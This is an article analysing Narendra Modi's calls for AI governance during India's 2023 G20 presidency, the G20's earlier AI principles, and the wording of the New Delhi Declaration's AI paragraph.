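# Narendra Modi and artificial intelligence in India's 2023 G20 presidency

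## The G20 and AI before the New Delhi summit

India chaired the G20, a forum of large economies, from 1 December 2022 to 30 November 2023. In 2023 Prime Minister Narendra Modi repeatedly urged governments to agree on a common approach to artificial intelligence (AI), and in September the leaders of every member government accepted one paragraph on the subject in the New Delhi Leaders' Declaration ("the Declaration"). The significance of the speeches and the paragraph depends on what kind of body the G20 is and on what its members had agreed before, as they had been including AI in their texts since 2018.

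### How the G20 works

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and, since the New Delhi summit, the African Union. Its finance ministers began meeting in 1999 and its leaders in 2008, during the financial crisis. The group has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat, and it does not vote. Members take one-year turns in the presidency, and each president works with its predecessor and successor in a "troika". In the *New Delhi Leaders' Declaration* (2023), the leaders called the group "the premier global forum for international economic cooperation" and acknowledged that it is not the place to settle geopolitical and security questions. AI raises both economic and security questions, but the G20 has mostly handled it as an economic matter, through its digital ministers.

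A G20 president shapes the agenda by picking the theme and priorities, chairing the meetings, inviting guests and usually writing the first drafts, but it can't make other members agree. The verbs in a declaration show how much support a president won for a proposal. "Endorse" signals firm approval, "welcome" is slightly weaker, and "take note" does little more than acknowledge that the proposal exists. In the Declaration, the leaders welcomed India's plan for an online repository of digital public infrastructure (shared systems for identity, payments and data on which other services run). They only took note of its proposed One Future Alliance, a voluntary scheme to help poorer countries build and pay for such systems.

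Most of a G20 declaration is finished before the leaders arrive. Officials in working groups negotiate the language on their subject, ministers adopt it, and the leaders' personal representatives, called "sherpas", bargain over the combined text. In its *Recap* of the 2023 digital ministers' meeting, Germany's development ministry (BMZ) described the ministers' text as the product of four working group meetings and many months of exchange between delegations.

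The G20 works by consensus, so any member can block a sentence. Negotiators have therefore found ways to record a disagreement without giving up the document. In the G20's *Leaders' Declaration* (2018), from Buenos Aires, the parties to the Paris climate agreement reaffirmed it in one paragraph, and in the next the United States reiterated its decision to withdraw. TUAC (2018), the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, judged that the summit's major outcome was that it produced a final text at all. The G20's *Bali Leaders' Declaration* (2022) recorded that "most members" condemned the war in Ukraine and that there were "other views", and a footnote noted one unnamed member's objections on debt. Indonesia's president told reporters that the debate on the Ukraine paragraph had run until midnight, according to the Indonesia Business Post.

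If these devices fail, the chair can publish a summary on its own authority, which is weaker than a text from all members. Indonesia's digital minister, Johnny Plate, had to do this in September 2022. In the G20's *Minister's Letter and Chair's Summary* (2022), he explained that his colleagues had not agreed on a ministerial declaration because of Ukraine, although they broadly agreed on all digital issues. India had a smaller version of this problem. In the G20's *Outcome Document and Chair's Statement* (2023), from Bengaluru, the digital ministers agreed unanimously on everything except paragraph 24, which was the chair's alone.

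The leaders' passages on AI from 2018 to 2021 carry no dissents of this kind. This is partly a sign of common ground, but the wording was probably also mild enough for the United States, China and Russia to accept without much dispute.

A G20 declaration is a political promise, not law. Governments do not sign or ratify it as they would a treaty, no court enforces it, and the next government can drop it with no penalty beyond embarrassment. When G20 leaders want binding rules, they support negotiating them in other forums. At Bali they committed to developing an "international legally binding instrument" on plastic pollution, in line with a resolution of the UN Environment Assembly, and aimed to finish by the end of 2024. They made no similar commitment on AI in any summit declaration between 2018 and 2022.

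The promises can still matter, because a G20 text can start work that later leads to binding rules. In 2021 the leaders backed a political deal on taxing multinational companies and asked officials to turn it into model rules and a multilateral instrument. But the legal force comes from that later instrument and from national legislation, both of which have to be written after the leaders agree.

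A host's speech carries even less weight, because it can politically commit only the speaker's own government. Tripathy, Nardelli and Valero (2023), reporting from New Delhi for Bloomberg, wrote that Modi asked the group for a framework on "human-centric" AI governance, and that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen suggested an oversight body similar to the UN's climate science panel. The text that the leaders accepted that weekend included neither proposal, but it promised further discussions on governance.

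### What the G20 had agreed on AI, 2018 to 2022

The G20's digital work began under China's presidency in 2016. Germany convened the first meeting of digital ministers the following year, and Argentina set up a shared repository of digital policies in 2018. The leaders first mentioned AI in their Buenos Aires declaration that December, saying in half a sentence that they would "continue our work on artificial intelligence, emerging technologies and new business platforms," but they attached no principle, task or date to this work.

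The G20's substantive commitments on AI came in 2019, under Japan's presidency, when trade and digital ministers met together for the first time, in Tsukuba on 8 and 9 June. Their *Ministerial Statement on Trade and Digital Economy* (2019) committed them to a "human-centered" approach to AI, guided by principles in an annex. They took the principles from a recommendation of the OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly rich countries. China, India and Russia belong to the G20 but not to the OECD, so the main effect of adopting the principles was to gain support from governments like theirs for a text the OECD had written.

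The G20's *AI Principles* (2019) are five:

- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: everyone with a stake in AI should pursue outcomes that benefit people and the planet, lower inequality among them.
- Human-centred values and fairness: "AI actors", roughly the people and organisations that build or run AI systems, should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and should install safeguards such as a capacity for human decision.
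- Transparency and explainability: people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those whom its output harms should be able to challenge it on the basis of plain information.
- Robustness, security and safety: a system should work properly and pose no "unreasonable safety risk", including under foreseeable misuse, and AI actors should keep its data and decisions traceable and manage its risks throughout its life.
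- Accountability: AI actors answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other principles.

Both the ministers and the leaders described these principles as non-binding. The wording is also soft, using "should" throughout, and four of the five principles include a qualifier about context, usually paired with one about the state of the art. China and Saudi Arabia accepted a text on respect for "democratic values", presumably more readily because it was not binding.

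The G20 members approved the annex's duties for those who build and run AI more firmly than their own duties as governments. The G20 "supports" the first section, which contains the five principles and concerns AI actors and other stakeholders. It only "takes note" of the second, under which governments should invest in research, adapt their regulation, prepare workers for change, and cooperate across borders on technical standards and on ways to measure progress.

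Three weeks later, G20 leaders said in the *Osaka Leaders' Declaration* (2019) that they "welcome" the principles, though later accounts usually say they endorsed them. They also committed to "a human-centered approach to AI", a phrase close to Japan's slogan for its future society. The idea had been in G20 texts for four years when Modi spoke of human-centric AI in 2023.

The next two presidencies nominally focused on carrying out the principles. Under Saudi Arabia in 2020, the G20 digital ministers each committed to advance the principles "in accordance with national priorities", which left each government to decide what that involved. They compiled examples of national policies on research, skills and trustworthiness, and noted the results of a dialogue on trustworthy AI in the pandemic. The leaders were vaguer in the G20's *Leaders' Declaration* (2020), from Riyadh, where they promised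 to keep promoting discussions among governments, companies and others, and took note of the examples.

At Rome in 2021, the G20 leaders said they would "advance the implementation" of the principles, the strongest wording in the series. They tied this to a fairly narrow concern, the needs of small firms and start-ups, and welcomed a collection of policy examples on helping such firms adopt AI. They also approved turning the digital task force into a regular working group, which gave officials a standing place to discuss AI. Neither the Riyadh nor the Rome leaders set a target, deadline or reporting requirement for the principles.

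The leaders' declaration from the 2022 Bali summit did not mention AI in any of its 52 paragraphs, though three of them covered digital matters such as connectivity, data flows, disinformation and skills. The digital ministers' summary from that year lists AI, alongside big data and cloud computing, among the technologies for which employers need trained workers. *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra 2024), a study from the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto, goes directly from the Rome summit to New Delhi in its history of the G20 and AI.

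India therefore inherited five voluntary principles, two collections of policy examples and a working group. It did not inherit any negotiation on international rules.

### The setting in 2023 and India's priorities

The Bali summit closed on 16 November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and India took over the G20 presidency the next day. Generative AI, which produces text, images or other material on request, came into wide public use within months, and heads of government who had left AI to their digital ministers began to address it themselves.

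The G7, a smaller group of advanced economies that does not include India, acted first. At a meeting in Japan in May 2023, its leaders expressed concern about AI's risks and launched cabinet-level talks, later known as the Hiroshima process, with results due by the end of the year. The talks produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, which the G7 leaders published on 30 October 2023. Both are voluntary, like the principles the G20 adopted in 2019, but they are much more specific about who should do what. The code is for developers of the most capable systems and covers matters such as testing before release.

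Britain, meanwhile, was preparing to host what Tripathy and colleagues called the first global summit on AI on 1 and 2 November. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak wanted Britain to lead in AI, and expected guests included the G7 leaders and the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and DeepMind. By the time the G20 met in New Delhi, the other two processes each had a deadline for producing something on AI. All G7 members also sit in the G20, and some may have seen little reason to open a third negotiation there. This is a guess about their motives, but it fits the modest text the G20 produced.

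The Indonesian chair's package of September 2022 describes India's plans for the digital working group under its incoming presidency. It lists three focus areas: cyber security in the digital economy, digital skilling, and "Public Digital Platforms" for the UN's development goals. AI was not among them, which is unsurprising because ChatGPT did not yet exist.

The list barely changed over the following year. The European Office of Cyprus listed three themes for the digital ministers' meeting in Bengaluru on 19 August 2023: digital public infrastructure, a safe and resilient digital economy, and digital skills. The platforms, now called digital public infrastructure, had moved from last place to first. India's Press Information Bureau reported that the minister in charge, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had stressed global collaboration on the same three subjects. Another official account, the Ministry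 of Information & Broadcasting's *G20 4th Digital Economy Working Group Meeting* (2023), opens with a quotation from Modi about digital public infrastructure.

India had good reasons for this choice. It had built such systems at home on a very large scale, with Aadhaar for identity and UPI for payments, and could offer them to other developing countries as a working model. It had no comparable AI product to show.

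The leaders kept the same order of importance in their Declaration. Its technology section has digital public infrastructure in the title and as the first of six topics, while AI comes last, after crypto-assets and central bank digital currencies. Of the twelve headline commitments in the preamble, one covers digital public infrastructure and none covers AI. India also secured a voluntary framework for digital public infrastructure, in addition to the repository and the alliance, but the AI paragraph came with no new instrument.

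AI was thus a secondary subject of India's digital agenda. It had no place among the working group's three priorities and gained prominence late in the year, mainly through Modi's speeches. The main dates from August to December 2023 were these:

- 16–18 August: fourth meeting of the G20 Digital Economy Working Group, Bengaluru
- 19 August: G20 digital economy ministers' meeting, Bengaluru
- 27 August: Modi's address to the B20, the G20's business forum, New Delhi
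- 9–10 September: G20 leaders' summit, New Delhi
- 30 October: G7 leaders' statement on the Hiroshima process
- 1–2 November: AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, United Kingdom
- 22 November: virtual G20 leaders' summit, with India in the chair
- 30 November: last day of India's presidency
- 12–14 December: summit of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental group, New Delhi

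## What Modi proposed between August and December 2023

Modi called for international cooperation on AI in four speeches in late 2023. He gave the first to business leaders, the next two to G20 leaders, and the last to a specialist AI group after India's G20 presidency had ended. He discussed AI briefly in the first three speeches, and the fourth was entirely about it.

| Speech | Risks he named | Remedy he proposed | Who was to act |
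|---|---|---|---|
| B20 business summit, 27 August | Job skills, algorithmic bias, disruption of whole sectors | "Ethical AI" and a solution under a global framework | Businesses and governments; the B20 was to discuss it |
| G20 summit, 10 September | None specific to AI | A framework for responsible, human-centric AI governance | The G20, with suggestions from India |
| Virtual G20 summit, 22 November | Deepfakes, "negative use" of AI | Global regulation | The leaders together |
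| GPAI summit, 12 December | Deepfakes, cyber attacks, data theft, terrorists with AI tools | A global framework with protocols for testing and deploying high-risk or frontier AI | All countries, within an unstated time limit |

The English texts come from PMIndia, the prime minister's official website, and are probably translations in part. Posts from his office quote lines from three of the speeches in Hindi, with one quotation half in English. A change from "framework" to "regulation" may therefore be partly the translator's choice, so single words are weak evidence of what Modi proposed.

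### The B20 speech

The B20 summit brought more than 1,500 delegates from about 55 countries to New Delhi. Modi spent most of his speech on supply chains, green credits and consumers. Near the end, he said cryptocurrencies needed a global framework that considered everyone with a stake in them. He said AI needed a similar approach because people were worried about retraining, biased algorithms and the effects on society. He called on governments and businesses to work together to spread "Ethical AI", a term he did not define.

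Accounts of the speech differ on whether he also called for a global framework for AI. The official summary, which PMIndia (2023) published the same day, mentions a global framework only for cryptocurrencies. But Swarajya, an Indian magazine, and The Federal's *PM Modi calls for ethical use of AI* (2023) both reported that he called for a global framework for the ethical use of AI.

The full transcript mostly supports the press reports. After listing the concerns about AI, Modi said that disruption was becoming deeper and more pervasive, and added, "This challenge requires a solution under a global framework." The official summary omits that sentence. Strictly, "this challenge" refers to disruption across different sectors, but the sentence comes in the middle of the passage on AI, and it's hard to see what else he could have meant.

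He also offered two precedents, aviation and finance, where he said the world had built frameworks as the industries grew. Civil aviation has a binding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, and a UN agency that sets standards under it. But bank regulation has the Basel standards, written by a committee of central banks and supervisors, which have no legal force until national authorities adopt them. Modi did not say which model he wanted for AI, and he asked the B20 only for "discussions and contemplation". He made a more concrete request on consumer policy, asking businesses to set up an annual international Consumer Care Day.

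### The proposal to G20 leaders

Modi first put the idea to other heads of government on 10 September, at the last session of the New Delhi summit. According to PMIndia's *PM’s Statement at G20 Summit Session 3*, he recalled the 2019 principles, said the group needed to go "one step further", and proposed "a framework for Responsible Human-Centric AI governance". He said India would contribute suggestions and that the aim was for all countries to benefit from AI in economic development, employment and research. He mentioned no danger from AI, and the "burning problems" he turned to next were cyber security and cryptocurrencies.

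The leaders had adopted the Declaration the day before, so the proposal came too late to change it. Modi may have intended it for later discussion, since he also suggested at the closing session that the leaders meet again online in November. The foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said the online meeting was partly to look at proposals leaders had made in September (Embassy of India, Cairo, *Transcript of Press Briefing by the Presidency*, 2023).

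Modi was much clearer about cryptocurrencies in the same speech. He wanted global standards to regulate them, pointed to the Basel standards as a model, and urged concrete steps as soon as possible. He named no model for AI, although he had mentioned finance and aviation two weeks earlier. He closed by asking the leaders to carry out five resolutions, none of them on AI, which covered green development, the UN's development goals, corruption, digital public infrastructure and reform of the development banks. The omission partly reflects timing, because the G20 had already agreed on those five matters and the AI framework was brand new. Still, the Declaration contained a paragraph on AI, so he could have included it.

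The European Commission had a clearer idea of what the new arrangement might look like. In *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20*, its president, von der Leyen (2023), told the leaders that Europe and its partners should develop a global framework for AI risks and eventually bring in the wider UN. She proposed a counterpart to the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, in which scientists, entrepreneurs and innovators would supply knowledge about AI's risks and benefits. The IPCC assesses research but does not regulate, so an AI version would presumably give governments a common set of facts and leave the rules to them.

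Von der Leyen gave no date or draft either, but officials could have started on her proposal by studying how the IPCC chooses its authors and approves its reports. Modi's proposal offered no comparable starting point. She supported his initiative on digital public infrastructure but did not mention his AI framework. Germany's finance minister, Christian Lindner, was more encouraging about the general direction. He said the G20 would address the ethics of AI in common rules and that experts were starting work that would deepen the following year, according to Bloomberg's *G-20 Broadens Debate on AI Risks and Mulls Global Oversight* (2023).

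### What "human-centric" meant

Modi did not define human-centric AI in any of the four speeches. Throughout the presidency he had been using "human-centric" to mean something much broader than technology. In *Human-Centric Globalisation*, an article about the presidency, he called for a shift from a "GDP-centric" view of the world to a human-centric one. His example from technology was digital public infrastructure, which can give bank accounts and digital identities to people who have neither. The article does not mention AI. On 10 September he cited India's willingness to share data from its moon mission as proof of its commitment to human-centric growth. At the G20 summit in 2025, according to PMIndia, he contrasted human-centric technology with "finance-centric" technology.

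The common theme is that growth and technology should reach people who missed out on earlier rounds. The G20's 2019 principles, by contrast, use "human-centred" mainly to mean respect for rights and the rule of law. A government can want both, but they call for different frameworks. A framework about distribution would fund computing power, training and services in local languages, while one about rights would put duties on the companies that build and run AI systems. Leaders who favoured "human-centric AI governance" in September could have had either in mind, so the phrase was easy to support but gave negotiators little guidance.

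### Deepfakes and the virtual summit

In November Modi began to stress the danger of deepfakes. On 17 November he told journalists at his party's headquarters that he had recently seen a video of himself dancing the garba, a Gujarati folk dance. It looked real, he said, but he had not danced the garba since school. Deccan Herald's *Deepfakes can create bigger crisis, warns PM Modi* (2023) reports that he worried about people in villages and small towns, who cannot check whether online content is real, and that he had asked Sam Altman of OpenAI whether a warning could be attached. He also urged the media to educate the public about deepfakes, according to narendramodi.in's *PM Modi addresses Diwali Milan programme at BJP HQ, New Delhi* (2023).

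The garba video then in circulation showed Vikas Mahante, who attends events as a Modi lookalike, dancing at a Diwali fair at a leisure centre in Harrow, London. It was not a deepfake. Gandhi (2023), in *Video of Narendra Modi Lookalike Viral As PM Doing Garba*, had traced it for the fact-checking site BOOM eight days before Modi spoke. Mahante confirmed this to BOOM, and the background and costumes matched other footage from the fair. His team also confirmed it to Alt News, another fact-checking site. Mahante said so again on Instagram after Modi's remarks, OdishaBytes reported in *PM’s Doppelganger Clarifies Viral Garba Video Was Not Deepfake, ‘It Was Him’*.

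Deepfakes are a real problem, but this video doesn't support the remedy Modi had asked Altman about, a warning label on AI-generated material. Someone had filmed a real man at a party, and other people had posted the clip with a false caption, so the label would not have caught it. The episode does support Modi's other worry, that ordinary people can't verify what they see online, since he evidently couldn't verify this clip himself.

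On the same day, Modi spoke to leaders of developing countries at the second Voice of Global South Summit, an Indian initiative. On access, he said that new technology should not become another source of division between North and South, and he then called for responsible use of AI, according to PMIndia's *PM’s Opening Remarks during the 2nd Voice of Global South Summit*.

He brought the two concerns together at the virtual G20 summit on 22 November. He told the leaders that India believed governments should work together on "global regulation" of AI, and that they had to understand how dangerous deepfakes were for individuals and society. According to PMIndia, he then said that AI "should reach the people, and it must be safe for the society." "Regulation" is a stronger word than "framework", and this was the only one of the four speeches in which he applied it to AI. He did not say what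 the regulation would require or who would write it. He hoped for the leaders' cooperation at the next step, the GPAI summit in December.

Modi's published remarks at this meeting contain none of the suggestions on AI that he had promised, although India had called the meeting partly to consider September's proposals. He did announce that India had finished the repository of digital public infrastructure agreed in September, with more than 50 systems from 16 countries, and he pledged $25 million to start a fund that would help poorer countries adopt such systems.

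Other leaders do not seem to have taken up his warning. At the briefing afterwards, a reporter asked whether they shared his concern about deepfakes, and Jaishankar replied that the issue "did not come up at all in the conversations today." Modi had raised it in his opening remarks, so Jaishankar presumably meant the discussion that followed. The finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, described a roadmap for cryptocurrencies on which the International Monetary Fund and two other bodies would report to the G20, but none of the Indian officials at the briefing mentioned any work on AI. Eight days later, on the last day of the presidency, Modi counted 87 outcomes and 118 adopted documents from India's year in his article *Towards a Brighter Tomorrow*, which did not mention AI.

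### The GPAI speech

Modi made his most detailed proposal on 12 December, at the GPAI summit in New Delhi. GPAI's members then were 28 countries and the European Union. Unlike the G20, it did not include China.

Modi listed more dangers than before, and more serious ones. He said AI could be the most important tool of development in the century or play the greatest part in destroying it. He named deepfakes, threats to cyber security, data theft, and terrorists who might get hold of AI tools or AI-equipped weapons. He proposed a global framework for the ethical use of AI, comparable to existing international agreements and protocols. According to PMIndia, it would include "protocols for testing and deployment of high-risk or frontier AI tools". He told the delegates not to waste a moment and said countries had to complete the framework "within a given time limit", but he did not specify the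 limit.

He also asked how much testing an AI tool should undergo before release and whether software watermarks could show that AI had generated something. He asked Indian officials whether an audit system could sort AI tools into red, yellow and green categories according to their capabilities. He raised these ideas for discussion and didn't commit India to any of them.

Modi described the G20's outcome fairly carefully. He said that India had "proposed" a framework and that the Declaration had reaffirmed members' commitment to the AI principles. He also said that all members had reached an understanding about AI's risks, which somewhat overstated what was a single paragraph, but he did not claim that the G20 had accepted his framework.

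I think Modi's proposals barely became more specific from August to November, judged by what an official would have had to do differently after each speech. The label changed from a global framework to a governance framework to global regulation, and the dangers he cited moved from bias and jobs to deepfakes, but none of the three speeches specified a rule. The December speech was a real advance because it identified a class of systems, frontier AI, and two stages, testing and deployment, at which rules should apply. The term "frontier AI" probably came from the British summit at Bletchley Park in early November, where India's junior technology minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, had discussed frontier risks with other ministers. By December India no longer held the G20 presidency, so Modi never put his most specific proposal to G20 leaders while chairing the group.

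### The case for joining access to safety

Modi's most distinctive idea was to link wider access to AI with protection from its harms. At GPAI, he argued that unequal access to technology had increased inequality in the last century, and that Global South countries would accept AI if they saw they had a crucial role in developing it.

This makes political sense because rules on AI need support from many governments, including some whose countries have few advanced AI companies and little computing power. If offered only restrictions, these governments may reasonably suspect that the leading countries are protecting their lead. Access gives them something to gain from the rules. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar exchange, in which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and keep a right to peaceful nuclear technology. India has never joined that treaty,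 which it regards as discriminatory, so its diplomats know how such a bargain looks to a country that considers the terms unequal.

Access also makes safety more urgent, because the people Modi most wanted AI to reach, in villages and small towns, were the same people who he said had no way to check a fake video. Giving them the technology without protection could do considerable harm, but withholding it to protect them would leave them behind again.

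Access and safety can also conflict. Making powerful tools widely available helps start-ups and farmers, but it may also help the terrorists Modi warned about. A workable policy would have to say which systems should spread freely and which need controls first. His December proposal suggests one answer, which is to test the most capable systems strictly and widely distribute more ordinary applications, such as the farming chatbot he described in the same speech. Modi did not make this distinction himself.

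A more basic objection is that Modi offered no institution to run the framework, no draft to negotiate and no date for finishing it. A short speech can't be expected to include treaty language, and von der Leyen had no draft or date either. But Modi was chairing the G20 when he gave three of the four speeches, and his officials could have circulated a paper after September. His government had already followed a proposal on digital public infrastructure with a finished product and money.

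The objection about dates needs some qualification. On 3 November, Chandrasekhar said he hoped to have a global framework on AI safety within six to eight months, around the time of the next AI safety summit in South Korea. He said GPAI would discuss it first. Mishra and Lele (2023), in *Hopeful of global AI safety rules in 6-8 months*, also quote him as saying that countries should agree on it in three to six months, and that three years of "intellectual debates" was not the Indian approach. But he was a junior minister expressing a hope to reporters, and Modi did not repeat the date in either of his later speeches.

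GPAI's members adopted their own declaration the day after Modi spoke to them. Jain (2023) reported in *GPAI adopts New Delhi declaration on artificial intelligence* that a task force or smaller group of countries would lay out broad principles and guardrails for regulating AI over the next few months, and that GPAI might then hold a mid-term meeting to discuss them.

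## What the leaders agreed in the Declaration

The G20 leaders addressed AI in paragraph 61 of the Declaration's 83 paragraphs, under the heading "Harnessing Artificial Intelligence (AI) Responsibly for Good and for All". This numbering follows the G20's official PDF; some web copies restart it in each section. The paragraph has about 160 words, with four sentences followed by three short undertakings.

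The Declaration also mentions AI briefly in two other places. In paragraph 24, on the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the UN's development targets for 2030, the leaders "recognise the role of" digital transformation, AI and advances in data. They then endorsed a set of principles on using data for development and welcomed an initiative to build data skills, but the paragraph contains no equivalent measures for AI. In paragraph 30, they promised to help schools and teachers keep pace with new technology, including AI.

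### The AI paragraph, sentence by sentence

The leaders stated that the rapid progress of AI "promises prosperity" and a larger digital economy. Their "endeavour" is to use AI for the public good by solving problems in a "responsible, inclusive and human-centric manner", while protecting people's rights and safety. Neither the leaders nor Modi defined "human-centric". The words around it fit both his meaning ("inclusive") and the meaning from 2019 ("rights").

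The leaders also said that eleven things "must be addressed" for AI to be responsible. Five concern the people AI affects: human rights, privacy, data protection, fairness and bias. Four concern how developers build and run the systems: safety, accountability, transparency and explainability (a single item), and "appropriate human oversight". The other two are ethics and regulation. Much of the list comes from the 2019 principles. "Must" is the strongest word in the paragraph, but the leaders did not say who must act, and "addressed" could mean anything from passing a law to holding a discussion. "Regulation" is an odd item because it is a way to deal with the other ten. The leaders may have meant that AI needs regulating, or only that governments have to decide how far to regulate it, so a government with either view could sign.

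In the fourth sentence, the leaders said they would work together to promote international cooperation and "further discussions on international governance for AI", in order to unlock AI's potential, share its benefits fairly and reduce its risks. They did not define international governance, which usually covers norms, rules, standards or institutions that states agree on. Read literally, the promise is quite weak, because the leaders undertook to promote discussions rather than to negotiate, and they did not say where the discussions would be held. The promise was still new for the G20, because none of the leaders' declarations from 2018 to 2022 mentioned international governance of AI.

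The three undertakings follow:

- The leaders reaffirmed their commitment to the 2019 principles and said they would "endeavour to share information" on ways of using AI in the digital economy. This covers uses of AI, so a government could keep its promise and tell the others nothing about accidents or failed safety tests.
- They "will pursue" a "pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach" that "maximizes the benefits" of AI and "takes into account the risks". A regulator can take a risk into account and then do nothing about it, so the benefits have the stronger verb.
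- They "will promote responsible AI for achieving SDGs". They did not specify which goals, or how.

"Will pursue" and "will promote" are the firmest of these verbs. To "reaffirm" is to renew an old promise, and to "endeavour" is only to promise to try. But these differences matter less than usual because even the firm verbs are attached to vague goals. Almost any AI policy short of a ban would count as pursuing a pro-innovation approach.

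A government is easier to hold to a promise when the text specifies who will act, by when and with what money, and who will check. The table shows whether the Declaration gives these details in its AI paragraph and for two other technologies in the same section.

| Promise | Who acts | By when | With what money | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote cooperation and discussions on AI governance | The members together | No date | None | No one |
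| Reaffirm the 2019 AI principles and try to share information | The members | No date | None | No one |
| Pursue pro-innovation AI regulation or governance | The members | No date | None | No one |
| Promote responsible AI for the SDGs | The members | No date | None | No one |
| Carry out recommendations on crypto-assets | The Financial Stability Board, standard-setting bodies, finance ministers and central bank governors | Ministers and governors to discuss the roadmap in October 2023 | None | No formal check, but the Board is to promote "effective and timely implementation" |
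| Build a repository of digital public infrastructure | India, with others contributing voluntarily | No date | None | No one |

Dasher, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Multilateralism*, used a similar test to count "strong" commitments in G20 leaders' declarations from 2008 to 2023. A strong commitment has to be specific, have a deadline, target or action plan, go beyond earlier promises, and do more than direct an institution that the G20 does not control. They excluded sentences in which the leaders only "recognise" a problem or "welcome" an agreement. They counted 39 strong commitments at New Delhi, two short of the record from Los Cabos in 2012, and quoted the promise of responsible AI for the SDGs among the highlights. That promise does not seem to pass their test, because it has no deadline, target or action plan.

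### Firmer language at the same summit

The leaders were firmer about crypto-assets. In paragraph 58 they wrote that they "endorse" recommendations on regulating crypto-assets and stablecoins (crypto-assets designed to hold a steady value) from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system. They asked the FSB and other standard-setters to promote the recommendations consistently across countries, so that firms could not move to the one with the laxest rules. They also welcomed a joint paper by the FSB and the International Monetary Fund, and sent its roadmap to their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss a month later.

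In paragraph 62, the leaders noted that many jurisdictions hoped to start exchanging tax information on crypto-assets by 2027. They asked the Global Forum, an international tax body, to work out a timeline and report to future G20 meetings.

None of this is binding, and the ministers were only asked to discuss it in October, but they would have a finished document from an institution with staff and a mandate to continue the work. The G20's list of documents annexed to the Declaration includes at least seven papers on crypto-assets and none with AI in the title. Paragraph 61 names no organisation, not even the OECD, which wrote the principles the leaders were reaffirming.

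The text on digital public infrastructure, in paragraphs 55 and 56, is softer than the text on crypto-assets. The leaders "welcome" a framework that they call voluntary and "suggested", and describe the subject as an "evolving concept". But the framework already existed as an annex to the text the G20 digital ministers had agreed in August. It divides such systems into technology, governance and community, and suggests principles for building them. India had also offered to build and maintain a repository of such systems, and a reader could check a year later whether it had done so.

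The Declaration was more specific about gender than about AI. The leaders created a working group on the empowerment of women and expected it to meet under Brazil's presidency. They asked the OECD and the International Labour Organization to report every year on the gap between men and women in the labour force, and they set a target of halving the digital gender gap by 2030. The G20's usual drafting style therefore doesn't fully explain why the AI paragraph was vague. A new working group on AI or an annual report on the 2019 principles would have been an ordinary request.

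The difference probably reflects preparation more than hostility to AI rules. Regulators had been working on crypto-assets through the FSB for years, while generative AI had been in wide public use for less than a year. According to *The G20 Summit*, an analysis by the German Marshall Fund, a US think tank, one of the many proposals then in circulation was a "Geotechnology Stability Board" modelled on the FSB, but the Declaration contains nothing like it.

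### The paragraph beside Modi's proposal

Paragraph 61 came a day before Modi's proposal of 10 September. Both use the words "responsible", "human-centric" and "governance", and both refer to the principles of 2019.

Modi proposed a framework for AI governance, but the leaders promised discussions. Their paragraph on AI does not use the word "framework", though they were willing to use it elsewhere, for digital public infrastructure and, in the paragraph on crypto-assets, for a "coordinated and comprehensive policy and regulatory framework". According to PMIndia, Modi also wanted to go a step further than the 2019 principles, which the leaders reaffirmed.

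Paragraph 61 also contains no rules for testing AI systems, no new institution, and no mention of frontier AI, deepfakes or military uses of AI. Most of these omissions can't fairly be counted as rebuffs to Modi, who had not yet called for testing rules or warned the leaders about deepfakes. The omission of military AI fits the leaders' view that security questions belong in other forums.

The Declaration covers the risks of AI more fully than Modi's speech on 10 September, in which he named no danger specific to AI. The leaders listed safety, biases, privacy and human oversight among the matters needing attention. Modi went further than they did on the arrangements for governing AI, but said less about what those arrangements would be for.

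The German Marshall Fund reports that Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, echoed Modi's call for a framework, although Japan was then leading the G7's own AI talks. US President Joe Biden argued for prioritizing responsible development, deployment and use, which is almost the wording already in paragraph 61.

### How governments negotiated the text

No drafting record of the AI paragraph is public, so it is impossible to say who proposed it, which governments objected to what, or whether an earlier version was stronger. Dasher and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which the presidency collects several rounds of comments on a draft before the sherpas negotiate the wording, and any member can contest any line. They also criticise the practice of negotiating in private. The talks "remained out of public view", according to Outlook Business' *How India Scaled Mt G20*, a review of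 a memoir by Amitabh Kant, who negotiated for India as its sherpa.

The digital ministers' text of 19 August has no paragraph on AI and mentions the subject only near the end, where the ministers welcomed Brazil's plan to work on it the following year. Paragraph 61 therefore did not come from the digital ministers, as it usually would have, and the sherpas presumably wrote or at least finished it. They may have started well before August. A draft declaration existed by mid-July, when Kant told the Hindustan Times that India was focusing on economic growth, climate action and digital transformation (Laskar, 2023, *Economy, climate action focus of G20 summit talks*). Kant also described a push for a governance framework, but for digital public infrastructure rather than AI.

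The wording gives weaker clues about which members shaped it. "Regulatory/governance" looks like a compromise between members that wanted to regulate AI and others that preferred a looser term. "Pro-innovation" was in the title of a British white paper on AI regulation published in March 2023, so Britain may have suggested it, though other governments used similar language.

Kant's own account, *G20 India leaders' declaration nearly failed. A non-negotiable plan saved it* (2025), is mostly about the war in Ukraine. He writes that the sherpas had exchanged more than 16 drafts on the war and were still stuck after settling every other paragraph. Among the settled issues, he singles out climate and energy as contentious and does not mention AI. According to Asianet Newsable, he told Modi an hour before the summit opened that some issues remained. When NDTV quoted him on the finished text, he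 again used climate as his example of a hard negotiation, citing the talks over a 43 per cent cut in emissions by 2030.

This suggests that the AI paragraph was fairly easy to agree, though a sherpa's memoir is a selective source, and Kant had an interest in presenting the summit as a success. In an article for the Indian newspaper Mint that October, Kapoor and Kant listed AI among the "flagship deliverables" on technology, but described the deliverable as "recognising the importance of harnessing" AI responsibly. Recognition is about the weakest thing a G20 text can offer, so even India's negotiator made no large claim for the paragraph. Kapoor also co-wrote *Navigating Multilateralism*, so that study's favourable treatment of the AI promise is less independent than it might appear.

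### Whether the paragraph was an advance

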